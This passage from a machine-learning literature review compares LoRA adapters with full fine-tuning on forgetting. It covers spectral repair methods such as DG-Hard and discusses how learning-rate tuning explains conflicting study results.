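SCLoRA avoided about 60 to 65 percent of the rise in perplexity and scored higher on the target task. This fits Xie and Alanwar's account, in which an intruder appears when the adapter's strongest direction passes a threshold. But clipping may not explain all of the improvement, because in a test on RoBERTa, writing the adapter as separate channels without clipping recovered almost half as much as the full method.

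Wi and Park also argue mathematically that larger singular values weaken what the model learned in pretraining. Their formula depends on the overall size of the adapter's change, so the same argument would support a lower learning rate. Comparing against ordinary LoRA at several learning rates would show how much the ceiling adds.

### Repairing a model after training

Abro and Tahir (2026), in *Spectral Unforgetting*, repair fully fine-tuned models without any further training. They assume that the useful part of a weight change lies in a few strong directions, and that the many weak ones are mostly noise that built up during training. Their method, DG-Hard, treats each matrix separately:

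1. Subtract the original matrix from the fine-tuned one and split the difference into channels.
2. Find the median singular value and calculate a cutoff from it. For a square matrix, this is about 2.86 times the median.
3. Delete every channel below the cutoff and add the rest back to the original matrix.

The experiment covered two models, with 3 and 4 billion weights, each fine-tuned on seven tasks and tested on nine outside benchmarks, which gave 126 results. Full fine-tuning lowered 30 of the scores by at least 3 points and raised 55 by at least 3. The table compares DG-Hard with two methods that limit the damage during training, with all figures relative to ordinary full fine-tuning. CoFi-Tune trains a selected range of layers and slows changes to important units.

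| Method | Outside losses avoided or repaired | Outside gains kept | Target score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| DG-Hard | 80.9% | 73.1% | 97.3% |
| CoFi-Tune | 80.2% | 16.7% | 96.2% |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 85.8% | 4.7% | 94.9% |

LoRA avoided most of the losses on the outside benchmarks but also missed nearly all the gains, which suggests that it reduced side effects in both directions. The comparison somewhat favours LoRA on losses, because Abro and Tahir chose the 30 results on which full fine-tuning had done badly, in some cases probably through bad luck. Selecting results by how full fine-tuning did also makes LoRA look worse on the gains.

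DG-Hard would not change an ordinary LoRA adapter. A rank-16 change to a matrix with 4096 rows and columns has at most 16 singular values above zero, so the median and the cutoff are both zero and DG-Hard keeps every channel. Shuttleworth and colleagues' repair for LoRA weakens the strong intruder directions, whereas DG-Hard removes weak channels. The harmful part of the change may therefore lie in different places for the two methods.

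*HyperRepair* (2026) describes another kind of repair, which freezes the fine-tuned weights and adds a separate correction. Turning the correction off restores the fine-tuned model's original answers.

### Can tuning explain the conflicting results?

The studies that compare LoRA with full fine-tuning set their learning rates in very different ways.

| Study and target task | Less forgetting | Learning rates |
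|---|---|---|
| Biderman and colleagues, code | LoRA | Best target score for each method |
| Liu and colleagues, mathematics | Full fine-tuning | Many rates for each, all counted |
| O'Neill and colleagues, customer tasks | About equal | Best validation loss for each method |
| Pandey, text classification | LoRA | The same for both |
| Tu and colleagues, physics | LoRA | 20 times as high for LoRA |
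| Brazilian clinical guidelines | Full fine-tuning | Only one rate reported |

A poor choice of learning rate can hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, with rates fixed in advance, LoRA scored 3.4 points below its best on the target task, while full fine-tuning scored only 0.2 below its own best. Careful tuning is rare in research on adapters. Li and colleagues reviewed 64 papers that compared adapters with other methods, often other adapters. Only seven clearly documented choosing each method's learning rate from at least three options using separate validation data.

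Hyperparameter tuning accounts for the disagreement on mathematics, where Liu and colleagues could reproduce either pattern by changing which learning rates they included. It may also account for much of Pandey's result and for the Brazilian result, since LoRA may have had unsuitable settings in both studies.

Learning-rate tuning probably doesn't explain why Biderman and colleagues' result on code differs from the tie in O'Neill and colleagues' experiments, because both teams chose each method's learning rate for the target task. But they measured different things. Biderman and colleagues gave multiple-choice tests to a model with no instruction tuning. O'Neill and colleagues used IFEval on models that scored 0.78 before training and so had probably already been instruction-tuned. LoRA may protect a model's knowledge better than its response habits. Biderman and colleagues also trained on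 more text, for up to 16 epochs, which gave full fine-tuning more time to do damage.

Their code result remains the best evidence that the adapter itself matters, since LoRA at rank 256 forgot much less than full fine-tuning at a similar target score. A lower learning rate for full fine-tuning might close that gap, as it nearly eliminated the damage in Joshi and colleagues' chemistry experiment. It might also prevent most of the learning, as it did on the bar exam. Researchers could test this by training models on code with both methods, using many learning rates and several seeds, and comparing models that reach the same HumanEval score.
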